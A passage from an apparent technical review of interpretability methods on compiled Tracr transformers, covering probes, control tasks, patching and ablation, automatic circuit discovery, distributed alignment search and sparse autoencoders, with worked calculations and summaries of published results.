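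Csordás and colleagues did not check whether transformers learn this scheme. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) still lists it only for the type of recurrent network that Csordás and colleagues studied. The survey's transformer examples have other shapes, such as circles for days of the week and spirals for numbers in two-digit addition. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the onion idea in another type of recurrent network, which repeats English words sound by sound. The scale shrank with position as expected, but the direction for each sound also rotated. Edits that included the rotation worked better than edits that changed only the scale.

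### Reading a variable before the network computes it

Probes can also detect a variable before the model computes it. In frac_prevs, the first MLP only copies is_x from the token's one-hot code, so a probe for is_x is 100% accurate right after the embedding. If we located each variable at the first layer where a probe can read it, we would attribute is_x to the embedding instead of the MLP. The same would happen with any variable that depends only on the current token, because a probe can map each token's direction to the variable's value for that token.

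After the MLP runs, the stream contains two copies of this information. A probe with a penalty on large weights gives both directions equal weight, but the attention head that computes the fraction reads only is_x. The probe's direction therefore differs from the one the network uses, and telling them apart requires editing one copy at a time.

Even frac_prevs can be partly read from the embedding. If the tokens are independent, the current token explains 1/*n* of the variance in the fraction at the *n*th token, so a probe on the embedding would have an R² of 1 at the first token, where the fraction equals is_x, but 0.1 at the tenth. After the second attention layer, R² is 1 at every token. This increase over the embedding is much better evidence that the attention layer computed something than the final R² is.

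In larger networks, random weights can produce readable variables as well. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through an MLP. A linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained MLP with about 100 hidden units. They suggest also checking how well the variables predict the activations. For an MLP with 1,024 hidden units, trained with a penalty on large weights, this gave an R² of 0.99, compared with about 0.2 for random weights.

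The reverse check is easy to misread for a compiled model. For four-token inputs drawn evenly from "a", "b", "c" and "x", we calculate that frac_prevs predicts only 18% of the variance in its model's final activations. That is close to the score for random weights, even though the fraction has its own direction. Most of the variance comes from the one-hot codes for tokens and positions, and adding these codes and is_x to the predictors raises the score to 100%. Kutluozen and colleagues define the check relative to a chosen set of variables, so a low score means that those variables explain little of the variance. It doesn't show whether each variable has its own direction.

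### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the usual safeguard against overrating a probe, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

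They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The MLP's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because such a probe can learn almost any labelling of the words.

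Control tasks also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both the real task and the control task. The early success of the is_x probe is an extreme case of this.

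On a Tracr model, a linear probe can learn any random labelling of the tokens perfectly from their one-hot code, so selectivity for is_x is zero at the embedding. This is a useful warning there, because the model hasn't computed is_x yet. But the token code stays in the stream, so selectivity is still zero after the MLP has written is_x to its own direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that selectivity assumes random labels can't already be encoded in the representation, and that assumption fails here.

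For a number, we could instead assign random labels to its values, for example by shuffling 0 to 4. A linear probe on the one-hot code can learn every shuffle, so its R² is 1 on both the true and the shuffled labels. A probe on the magnitude also has an R² of 1 on the true labels, but its average over all 120 possible shuffles is 0.25. The difference between real and control scores is therefore 0 for the one-hot code and 0.75 for the magnitude, although both contain the same information. This control would help a researcher tell the two encodings apart, but a difference of 0 doesn't mean that the one-hot code fails to represent the number.

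Researchers have argued over how to design these baselines. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that fixed random labels make an unnatural task, best solved by pure memorisation, and proposes a control function as the baseline instead. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) found that the two approaches lead to nearly the same choice of probe. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy in their 2026 survey.

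### Information that the network doesn't use

A control task tests whether the probe did the work itself, but not whether the network uses what the probe reads. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) reports a clear case of this with numbers in a trained transformer. The model receives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and outputs that digit of *N* written in base *B*. It got 99.83% of new combinations right. The textbook method is to compute *B^D*, divide *N* by it, round down and take the remainder after division by *B*.

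Linear regression on the residual stream at the token for *D* recovered *B^D* with an R² of 1.00 and *N*/*B^D* with 0.96. Regression on the raw values of *N*, *B* and *D* reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so simple correlations with the input don't fully explain the probes' accuracy. But probes also recovered much of these quantities from networks with the same architecture and untrained weights, in some cases nearly as well as from the trained networks.

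Darade and Thorat then used patching to find out what the output positions read from the *D* token. They replaced what attention carried from that token with the corresponding vectors from another input. A different *N* or *B* in the other input never changed the answer, as it should have if the output positions were reading *N*/*B^D* there. When only *D* differed, the model gave the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions therefore took only information about *D* from that token, even though the probes could read the quotient there.

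This result covers one route through the network. *N* and *B* reach the output positions mostly by separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the model combines them there, so it may still do a similar division at those positions.

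## Patching and ablating a number stored as a magnitude

In Darade and Thorat's network, probes could read a quotient at a token, but patching showed that later positions took only the digit position from that token. For a compiled model, we can calculate in advance what each patch or ablation should do. The calculations below for frac_prevs and the sorting program follow from Tracr's construction and are not published experiments.

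### Changing one value

On the input "bos x a c x", the first MLP writes 1, 0, 0 and 1 along the is_x direction at the four tokens after "bos", and the model outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Suppose we replace the 0 at "a" with the 1 that the MLP writes at the same position on the input "bos x x c x". The attention head now averages 1 and 1 at that position, 1, 1 and 0 at the next, and 1, 1, 0 and 1 at the last, so the outputs become 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. The first output doesn't change because prevs never selects a later token.

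These are also the outputs for "xxcx" itself, so changing the activation had the same effect as changing the variable in the program.

If we set is_x at "a" to 1/2 instead of 1, the outputs are 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 5/8, so each moves half as far. In general, adding δ to is_x at one token adds δ/*n* to the output at the *n*th token, for that token and every later one. Trying only 0 and 1 wouldn't show that the relationship is linear, because a straight line fits any two points.

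Whether an edit has such a smooth effect depends on the component that reads the number. In the sorting program, an MLP puts the stored count, 1/(1 + *w*), into buckets, so a small edit changes nothing, but a slightly larger one changes the count.

### Removing a value

Now suppose we ablate is_x by writing the same number at every token. The result depends heavily on which number we choose:

| Replacement for is_x | Output at every token | Outputs unchanged | Mean squared change |
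|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0.403 |
| 1/2, the average over the four tokens | 1/2 | 2 of 4 | 0.069 |
| 2/5, the average including "bos" | 2/5 | 0 of 4 | 0.096 |
| 1/4, the average over random strings of "a", "b", "c" and "x" | 1/4 | 0 of 4 | 0.174 |

Replacing is_x with zeros makes the model output the correct answer for a different input, one without an "x", such as "acca". If we instead replace it with an average of 1/2, half of the outputs are still correct, even though is_x is the only intermediate variable the program computes. Measured by squared change, is_x looks almost six times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

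Both replacement values, 0 and 1/2, are valid for a magnitude because every point along its direction represents some number. A value of 0 means "not an x". A normal run never sets is_x to 1/2, but the head that reads is_x only computes averages, so 1/2 counts as half an x.

A one-hot code is different because exactly one of its entries must be 1. A vector of zeros doesn't represent any value, and an average spreads the 1 over several entries. For example, the last head of the sorting program moves each number to its place by matching a one-hot code for the destination against the position codes. A match scores 100, and "bos" always scores 50. If we replace the destination codes with zeros, every number scores 0. If we replace them with their average over five numbers, each entry is 0.2 and every number scores 20. In both cases "bos" scores highest, so the head doesn't move any numbers.

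Ablating the one-hot code causes an obvious breakdown, while ablating the magnitude produces ordinary-looking fractions. Nothing in the zero-ablated outputs would look wrong, but a careful observer could still spot the mean ablation, because the model outputs 1/2 after one token, when the fraction has to be 0 or 1.

A stored value of zero doesn't always mean "none", either. If we zero the stored value 1/(1 + *w*) in the sorting program, it falls below every bucket, and the MLP returns the largest count on its list. The mean is also misleading, because the stored values for counts 0 to 4 average 0.457, which the MLP maps to a count of 1, although the average count is 2.

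*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the usual argument for taking replacement values from another input, which is that a component then only receives values it could really take. For is_x, this rules out a value that would mean half an x. It also rules out the graded edits that show how the head uses the number, so there is a case for using both replacements from other inputs and graded edits.

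### A used variable and its unused copy

After the first MLP, the residual stream represents each "x" twice, in the token's one-hot code and in is_x. Unlike a probe, an edit can show which copy the network uses.

If we set the direction for token "x" to 1 at the "a" position after the first MLP, the outputs remain 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, because no later component reads the token code. If we set is_x to 1 there instead, the outputs become 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4.

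Making the same edit to the token direction before the first MLP has the full effect, because the MLP computes is_x from that direction. Whether the network uses a direction therefore depends on the layer.

The edit has to change one copy and leave the other alone. Let *u* be a direction of length 1. Patching along *u* means replacing the activation *h* with

*h′ = h + u(uᵀ(h_source − h))*

Suppose *u* gives the token direction and is_x equal weights of 1/√2, as the probe with a penalty on large weights does. When the source token is "x" and the original token is "a", both coordinates need to rise by 1. Multiplying the term in the inner brackets by *uᵀ* gives 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2, and multiplying that by *u* raises each coordinate by 1. The outputs are the same as if we had patched is_x alone.

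Patching along the probe's direction therefore works perfectly, even though half of that direction has no effect. More inputs wouldn't help us tell the two copies apart, since they match on every input. We can separate them here only because the compiler has labelled the coordinates.

### Automatic circuit discovery on compiled models

Researchers have mostly used compiled models to test automatic methods for finding circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, ACDC. It works backwards from the output, replacing one connection at a time, and permanently removes the connection if replacing it worsens the match to the original output by less than a threshold.

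They tested it on two Tracr models, frac_prevs (which they call tracr-xproportion) and a program that reverses a list. They replaced activations with either zeros or activations from a different input in the dataset, then measured the change in the output by L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The known circuits have 10 connections for frac_prevs and 15 for the reversal program.

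The comparison included two older methods. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components it can mask, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters. Each method's score is the area under a curve that plots correctly included connections against wrongly included ones as the threshold varies. Perfect recovery scores 1 and random ranking scores about 0.5.

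| Method | Fraction, other input | Fraction, zeros | Reversal, other input | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| SP | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve pessimistically, which can push a score below 0.5. Even so, it is odd that ACDC recovers both circuits perfectly when it replaces activations with zeros but does badly when it replaces them with activations from other inputs. Conmy and colleagues prefer the second method because zeros can take a model far from its normal activations.

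In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) traced the problem to the known circuit used to score the methods. For frac_prevs, this circuit includes the connection from the input to the attention head, which carries the position codes the head uses to identify earlier tokens. But position codes are the same for every input, so replacing them with those from another input changes nothing. A method that makes this replacement is therefore right to drop the connection.

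The connection does matter when its value is replaced with zeros. We calculate that the head would then lose all its attention scores, attend equally to all five positions, including "bos", and output 2/5 everywhere. When Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to the connections that matter when values are replaced with those from other inputs, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. For this test, they had adapted SP and HISP to score connections instead of components.

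The same problem could explain the even lower scores on the reversal program. If all inputs have the same length, each position always sends its token to the same place. Replacing the length or the destination with its value from another input would then change nothing, although the program computes both.

This explanation doesn't fit well with how Conmy and colleagues describe their replacement inputs. They write that they randomised the position codes so that ACDC would find components that depend only on position. That should have made the disputed connection matter, so something else may have lowered their scores too.

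Knowing every weight isn't enough to define a single correct circuit, because we also have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task.

Later methods have also done well on these models. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*) gives each connection a mask between 0 and 1 and trains all the masks together by gradient descent, with pressure to close as many as possible. It then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. With zeros as the replacement, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly.

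Mask training works well with a number stored as a magnitude. If the mask on the connection carrying is_x is at 0.7, the outputs of frac_prevs are 0.7 times their normal values, so the error falls smoothly as the mask rises toward 1.

However, Edge Pruning needed different settings to get perfect scores on the two programs. It took 720 training steps for the fraction and 6,000 for the reversal, and Bhaskar and colleagues report that the strength of the pressure was tricky to set for the reversal. This makes the result weaker evidence for how the method would perform on an unknown circuit.

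The pruning method in *Circuit Compositions* (2024) recovered every neuron in the compiled circuits of four programs that copy, echo, reverse and swap strings, and the pruned models scored 100% on faithfulness to the originals. A dictionary-based method in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also scored a perfect 1.0 at finding which parts of the attention heads write to the residual stream in four Tracr models, including the fraction program.

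All of these scores measure only whether a method found the right components, neurons or connections. A model that computed the fraction of "a" tokens would have the same circuit as frac_prevs, so it could get the same perfect score.

Conmy and colleagues came closest to recovering a variable when they ran ACDC on individual neurons and residual-stream dimensions of the fraction model. The circuit they found contained no unused parts. Since Tracr gives each number its own coordinate, such a circuit isolates the directions for is_x and frac_prevs. A researcher would still have to find out what the numbers along those directions mean, for example with the graded edits above.

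The choice of replacement also affects how circuits in other models are scored. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits in language models and in networks retrained to follow known programs. In one task, a language model is given a year and must complete a second year so that it is later than the first. The usual score ranked the circuit that gave a later year less often above the other in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other inputs, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. The researchers tested the circuits' answers using replacements from other inputs, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

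### Learning which direction to patch

In a trained network, or a compiled one with a rotated residual stream, a variable can lie along any direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction from patching experiments. The researcher proposes an algorithm, chooses one of its variables and a place in the network, and decides how many dimensions *k* to allow. DAS then repeats the following steps:

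1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the activation at the chosen place in each run.
2. Rotate both activations with the same matrix.
3. Copy the first *k* coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation, and finish the base run.
4. Compute what the algorithm would output for the base input if the variable had its value from the source input.
5. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.

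The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new input pairs for which the two outputs agree. The standard version is designed for categorical outputs, so for frac_prevs we would have to minimise the squared error instead and count outputs as equal if they are within some small tolerance.

With *k* = 1, DAS should be able to find the is_x direction at a token after the first MLP and reach 100%. It should likewise find the frac_prevs direction after the second attention layer. But after the first MLP, the direction that gives equal weight to is_x and the token code also scores 100%, as the calculation for the probe's direction showed, so DAS could return either. It could even score 100% before the first MLP, by patching the token "x" direction from which the MLP computes is_x.

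The number of dimensions a swap needs can help distinguish the two encodings. A magnitude needs only one, however many values it takes. A one-hot code with five values needs four for an exact swap between any two codes, because the differences between the codes span four dimensions. A researcher could therefore increase *k* in DAS until the score reaches 100%. This wouldn't work for is_x, since a one-hot code with two values also needs only one dimension. Fewer than four dimensions may also be enough for the five-value code if later components use only part of its information, such as a weighted sum of the entries.

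A perfect DAS score doesn't show how a number is scaled, because DAS copies a stored value from one run to another without decoding it. It would score equally well on a count stored as *w* and a count stored as 1/(1 + *w*). An edit halfway between two stored values would reveal the difference. In the sorting program, counts of 0 and 4 are stored as 1 and 0.2, and their midpoint, 0.6, gives a count of 1 instead of the 2 that a linear scale would give.

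DAS also cannot distinguish is_x from its opposite. A program could instead mark every token other than "x", average the marks and subtract the result from 1. Any patch that swaps is_x also swaps 1 − is_x, so both programs would score 100%.

DAS has a good record on trained models. Mueller and colleagues compared methods for locating variables in language models, on tasks including two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. DAS performed best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons.

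### The objection from nonlinear maps

DAS uses a rotation, which assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption by allowing any reversible function, called an alignment map, in place of the rotation. It proves that any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network that solves the task, so that every patch gives the right result.

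The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable and that every layer retains enough information to identify the input. It must be possible to produce any output by choosing a suitable activation at any layer, and the network must have room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions mostly hold for language models, at least approximately.

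Roughly, the result is possible because a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from the activation, compute the variable, and, after the swap, output an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The test then succeeds even if the network never computed the variable.

Their experiments show that this happens in practice. One task was to say whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the match between a small trained network and the algorithm got much worse in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer, and even networks with random weights reached over 80%.

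The language model experiments used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights at 100% accuracy. The maps also matched it, less accurately, to fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues note that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. Finding it might require complete knowledge of the network and every input, which would be extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. This is a reasonable defence of such tests, but their results weaken it because they measured accuracy on held-out data.

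Keeping the map linear is a stronger defence. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues accept that the linear restriction avoids the trivial result, but object that it assumes how networks encode information. If that assumption is wrong, a search can miss the encoding. Csordás and colleagues failed to find separate linear subspaces in small networks that could repeat the sequences, and found that these networks used onion representations instead.

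When a Tracr model stores a number on its own direction, the linear assumption is correct by construction. Applying a nonlinear function to that one coordinate wouldn't change the test. For example, taking the logarithm of a positive number, swapping it and converting it back has the same effect as swapping the number itself. A nonlinear map can do more than a linear one only if it combines several coordinates.

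But a linear map that combines several positions can also do part of the network's computation. Right after the first MLP, no component has computed a fraction yet. For "xacx", the values of is_x are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. For "xxxa", the average is 3/4. Adding 1/4 to all four values in the "xacx" run raises the last output to 3/4, as if we had swapped the fraction. This edit is a patch along a single direction that spans the four tokens, so a version of DAS that searched all positions together could locate the last token's fraction one layer before the network computes it. Patching one token at a time would prevent this.

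Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the older debate over how powerful a probe should be, and note that Arora and colleagues (2024) have already applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to this kind of test. Another useful check is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the map scores as well there, its score is weak evidence about what the trained or compiled weights do.

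## Sparse dictionaries on compiled activations

Probes and patches require the researcher to name a variable first, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs only activations. On a compiled model, we can check whether the compiler's variables appear in the autoencoder's dictionary and whether a latent's size matches the number it should represent. We can work out much about that size from the training objective before training anything. The calculations under the next four headings follow from that objective and Tracr's weights, and are not published experiments.

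### What the penalty does to a number

The standard sparse autoencoder's penalty is *L* times the sum of the latents' activations, which are never negative. Every reconstruction includes a constant vector. The dictionary vectors all have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

Suppose a number *v* has a direction to itself, *v* is never negative, and the dictionary contains exactly that direction. Leaving out the constant vector for now, a latent with activation *a* gives the loss

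*(v − a)² + La*

This is smallest at *a* = *v* − *L*/2, or at *a* = 0 if *v* is below *L*/2. The encoder can produce exactly these values, because it computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. For frac_prevs, two penalty strengths give:

| Stored fraction | Latent when *L* = 0.1 | Latent when *L* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1/3 | 0.283 | 0.133 |
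| 1/10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1/20 | 0 | 0 |

With *L* = 0.1, the latent value for 1/2 is nine times the latent value for 1/10, although 1/2 is only five times 1/10. The differences between nonzero latent values are unchanged, so a researcher who knows *L* can recover the original values by adding *L*/2. This correction doesn't work for values that have become zero, so at the same *L*, one "x" among twenty tokens can't be distinguished from no "x".

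A one-hot code hardly suffers. Its 1 becomes 0.95, and any sensible cutoff still separates that from 0.

The shift also causes errors if we feed the reconstruction back into the network. In Tracr's sorting program with *L* = 0.1, the stored value 1/(1 + *w*) for a count of 2 becomes 0.283 instead of 0.333, which the MLP reads as 3. The value for a count of 3 becomes 0.2, which the MLP reads as 4. A weaker penalty still causes errors, but only at larger counts. With *L* = 0.02, the shift is 0.01, which turns a count of 9 into 10.

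### One number, two latents

Because latents can't be negative, a variable that takes both signs needs one latent for each. For example, the output of Tracr's bracket program, pair_balance, runs from −1 to 1. A dictionary would normally have one latent for "more opening than closing" and another, pointing the opposite way, for the reverse, so neither latent alone represents the whole variable.

This can also happen to numbers that are never negative, because the penalty doesn't apply to the constant vector. Training can therefore set the constant to a typical value and use the latents only for deviations from it. Suppose a count is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 equally often. If the constant is 0 and a single latent represents the count, the latent averages about 2 and the penalty about 2*L*. If the constant is 2, one latent can represent the values above 2 and another the values below. The deviations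 are then 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the penalty averages about 1.2*L*.

For a small *L*, the constant that minimizes the loss is the variable's median. A variable that is zero more than half the time, as is_x is on random strings of four letters, has a median of zero, so it keeps a single latent, and when that latent is zero, so is the variable. A count that is usually positive is split into one latent for values above the median and another for values below it, so a latent at zero could correspond to any value on the other side of the median.

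### Merged variables

After the first MLP of the frac_prevs model, every "x" has a value of 1 on the token's own direction and 1 on is_x. Two separate latents would need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct both values. A single latent whose vector weights the two directions equally needs only √2, or about 1.41, so merging them lowers the objective.

A probe with a penalty on large weights finds the merged vector, and ablating this vector wouldn't reveal that half of it has no effect. Training the dictionary on the MLP's output instead of the whole stream would avoid the problem, because the MLP writes only is_x.

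Merging can keep reducing the latents' total activation until each distinct vector has its own latent. The total can never be less than the length of the vector the latents add up to, and a latent devoted to that one vector reaches this minimum. Compiled models with short inputs have few distinct vectors. With four-token inputs made from "a", "b", "c" and "x", the frac_prevs stream ends up with only 40, not counting "bos". A dictionary with a few dozen latents could come close to memorising them all.

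When the fourth token is "a", the fraction can be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the magnitude encoding puts the four resulting vectors on a straight line. A latent in the standard autoencoder, like a yes/no probe, fires when a weighted sum crosses one threshold, so it can't fire for 1/4 without also firing for 0 or 1/2. The autoencoder therefore can't have separate latents for the middle fractions, although it can easily have one for each pair of token and position.

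### Keeping only the largest latents

Many newer dictionaries don't penalize the size of the activations. A TopK autoencoder, the type that Korznikov and colleagues used, instead keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, *a* no longer shrinks below *v*.

Small numbers can still be lost, though, because only the *k* largest latent activations are kept at each position. At the end of the frac_prevs model, each position needs three latents: one for the token, one for the index and one for the fraction. With *k* = 2 and the same dictionary, the fraction would be dropped at almost every position, because it is usually below 1 and the other two are at least 1. Learning one latent for each pair of token and index could leave room for the fraction. There is also still an incentive to merge latents, since each merged pair frees one of the *k* places.

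Competition between latents also removes the restriction to one threshold. In a TopK dictionary, a latent fires only if its activation is among the k highest, much as a multi-class probe selects the class with the highest score. The dictionary could therefore divide one magnitude into ranges, each with its own latent. So finding a latent that fires only at the value 2 doesn't establish that the network has a separate direction for 2.

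### The test on Tracr models

The only direct test on compiled models seems to be in Charles O'Neill and Thang Bui's *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024). They use a dictionary to identify which attention heads belong to a circuit. In a language model, they collect positive examples, where the model needs the circuit, and similar negative examples with no correct answer. They train a small autoencoder on the heads' activations and label each head on each example with the index of its strongest latent. A head counts as part of the circuit if many of its labels appear only on positive examples.

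O'Neill and Bui applied this to four Tracr programs: reversing a list, computing the running fraction (frac_prevs), sorting, and sorting by frequency. They used 250 positive examples of at most six tokens for each program. A Tracr model performs its single task on every input, so they created negative examples by altering the activations directly. If a head's query, key or value weights were all zero, they added random noise to the corresponding vector; otherwise, they set the vector to zero. They trained the autoencoder on 10 examples and used all 500 to count labels. The area under the curve was 1.0 for all four programs.

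This is weak evidence even about finding heads. On positive examples, an unused head always outputs the same zero vector, while a used head outputs something else. On negative examples, the pattern is reversed. Checking whether a head's output is ever nonzero on normal inputs would also score 1.0, without a dictionary. O'Neill and Bui call the task relatively simple because they corrupted the activations directly. In GPT-2, their dictionary did better than the plain difference in average activations.

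The test provides almost no evidence about magnitudes. The score is about which parts of the heads matter, and the method keeps only the index of the strongest latent, not how strongly it activates. If the dictionary had one latent for the fraction, 1/3 and 1/2 would get the same label.

The dictionary also seems never to have received a fraction. The test covered query, key and value vectors, which under Tracr's rules should hold only categories, zeros and ones. The fraction first appears in the head's output.

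One of their GPT-2 results hints at a difficulty with numbers. For two of three tasks, 10 examples were enough to count the labels. The third task, completing a later year, needed all 250 positive and 250 negative examples. O'Neill and Bui suspect this is because there are a hundred possible two-digit endings.

### Why InterpBench left dictionaries out

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) would have been the obvious place for a better test. It is a benchmark of networks with known circuits, most of them trained to follow Tracr programs. Gupta and colleagues point out that a feature-finding method should recover the values of the nodes in the known circuit, but they left out this comparison because each network performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition.

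That is a good reason to test whether dictionaries undo superposition in other models, such as models that run several circuits at once or compiled models squeezed into fewer dimensions. It's a weaker reason not to test dictionaries on these models at all. In the calculations above, shrinkage, splitting and merging all occur even in the easiest case, a model with no superposition, 14 dimensions and a direction for every variable.

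No later published work appears to test sparse autoencoders on Tracr's models or on models retrained to follow them. The rest of the evidence comes from other settings where researchers know the variables.

### Counters in small trained transformers

In the closest setting, the relevant numbers are known, but the weights are learned rather than compiled. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages and then trained dictionaries on the first layer's output. One language consists of matched brackets of two types, where the natural variable is depth, the number of brackets still open. Another consists of arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its operands, where the natural variable is the number of expressions still needed to complete the sequence. The transformers produced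 valid strings more than 99% of the time, so they must track something like these numbers.

The dictionaries didn't contain a latent that equalled the depth or the counter. For brackets, Menon and colleagues found a latent that fires only above a certain depth, for example 11 when the average depth was 8.3. One threshold on a magnitude would produce this. They also found latents that link an opening bracket to its partner, and the sizes of these latents' activations at the two brackets together determine the depth. They showed this in a plot but didn't turn it into a score for size.

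For expressions, one latent fires exactly when the counter is 1. The counter reaches 0 at the end of a complete expression, so 1 is a middle value, and a single threshold on a magnitude couldn't isolate it. Either the transformer encodes the counter in more than one dimension, or competition in the TopK dictionary isolated the value, but we can't tell which from the latent alone.

Menon and colleagues then set this latent to zero, to its largest value and to the negative of that value while the transformer completed a sequence. If the transformer used the latent as a counter, it should have written too many or too few expressions. Instead, prompts that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions got the correct number under every setting. The transformer clearly counts, but apparently not through this latent. Changing the token code in frac_prevs after the first MLP would also leave the output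 unchanged.

Dictionaries trained with the penalty on activation size did much worse than TopK ones. They consistently failed to yield interpretable latents. Menon and colleagues also replaced the first layer's output with the dictionary's reconstruction and checked how often the transformer still produced valid strings. Without any normalisation, and averaged over the other settings, the results were:

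| Language | Penalty on size | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.01% | 49.27% |
| Expressions | 33.31% | 99.88% |
| Simple English | 0.29% | 92.46% |

Shrinkage may be part of the explanation, because it distorts every reconstruction. But the averages include a range of penalty strengths, and nobody separated the effect of shrinkage from the effect of too strong a penalty.

### Synthetic activations with thousands of known features

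In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations without a network, using 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. On each sample, a random subset of about 34 features fires, each with a random strength, and the activation is the sum. Some features can fire only if a "parent" feature does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train dictionaries with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples.

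The benchmark has two main scores for the latents. One matches each latent to a known direction and averages the cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction. The other, F1, measures how well a latent fires on the same samples as its matched feature. Neither depends on the size of a latent's activations, so replacing every positive activation with 1 would leave both scores unchanged. Size does affect a third score, the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, but it is computed for the whole vector. The type of dictionary with the best reconstruction scored poorly on direction and firing.

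Even at detecting whether a feature was present, the best dictionary reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while supervised linear probes on the same activations averaged 0.974. Every feature in this data is a direction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the dictionaries and their training caused the gap, not the assumption of linear features. More strongly correlated features gave better reconstruction but slightly lower F1, which they take as a sign that the dictionaries mix correlated features into one latent. This fits the calculation for "x" and is_x.

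Features in the standard version of the benchmark are closer to switches than to numbers. When a feature fires, its strength is usually near 4 or 5, with a spread of about 0.5, so its direction rarely holds intermediate values such as 1/10 or 1/2.

One of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's variations makes the strengths more graded by raising the spread from 0.5 to as much as 10. F1 then dropped for every type of dictionary, while the match in direction improved. They explain that weak firings are hard to tell from the noise of overlapping directions. Part of the drop may also come from how the generator handles negative strengths. It replaces them with zero, and at a spread of 10 nearly a third of the draws are negative. The benchmark still counts these as firings, but they add nothing to the activation, so no dictionary could detect them. It therefore isn't clear how much of the drop comes from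 the graded values themselves.

Oddly, the older dictionaries, which penalize the size of latent values, matched directions best at high spreads. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. The result doesn't conflict with the derivation above, because a latent can have the right direction even when its values are shrunken.

### What the usual benchmarks score

For real language models, researchers have to compare dictionaries by indirect scores, most of them from the SAEBench suite. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these scores. It repeated each one with different random seeds, tracked it over training, and compared three of them with the ground truth on synthetic activations from SynthSAEBench.

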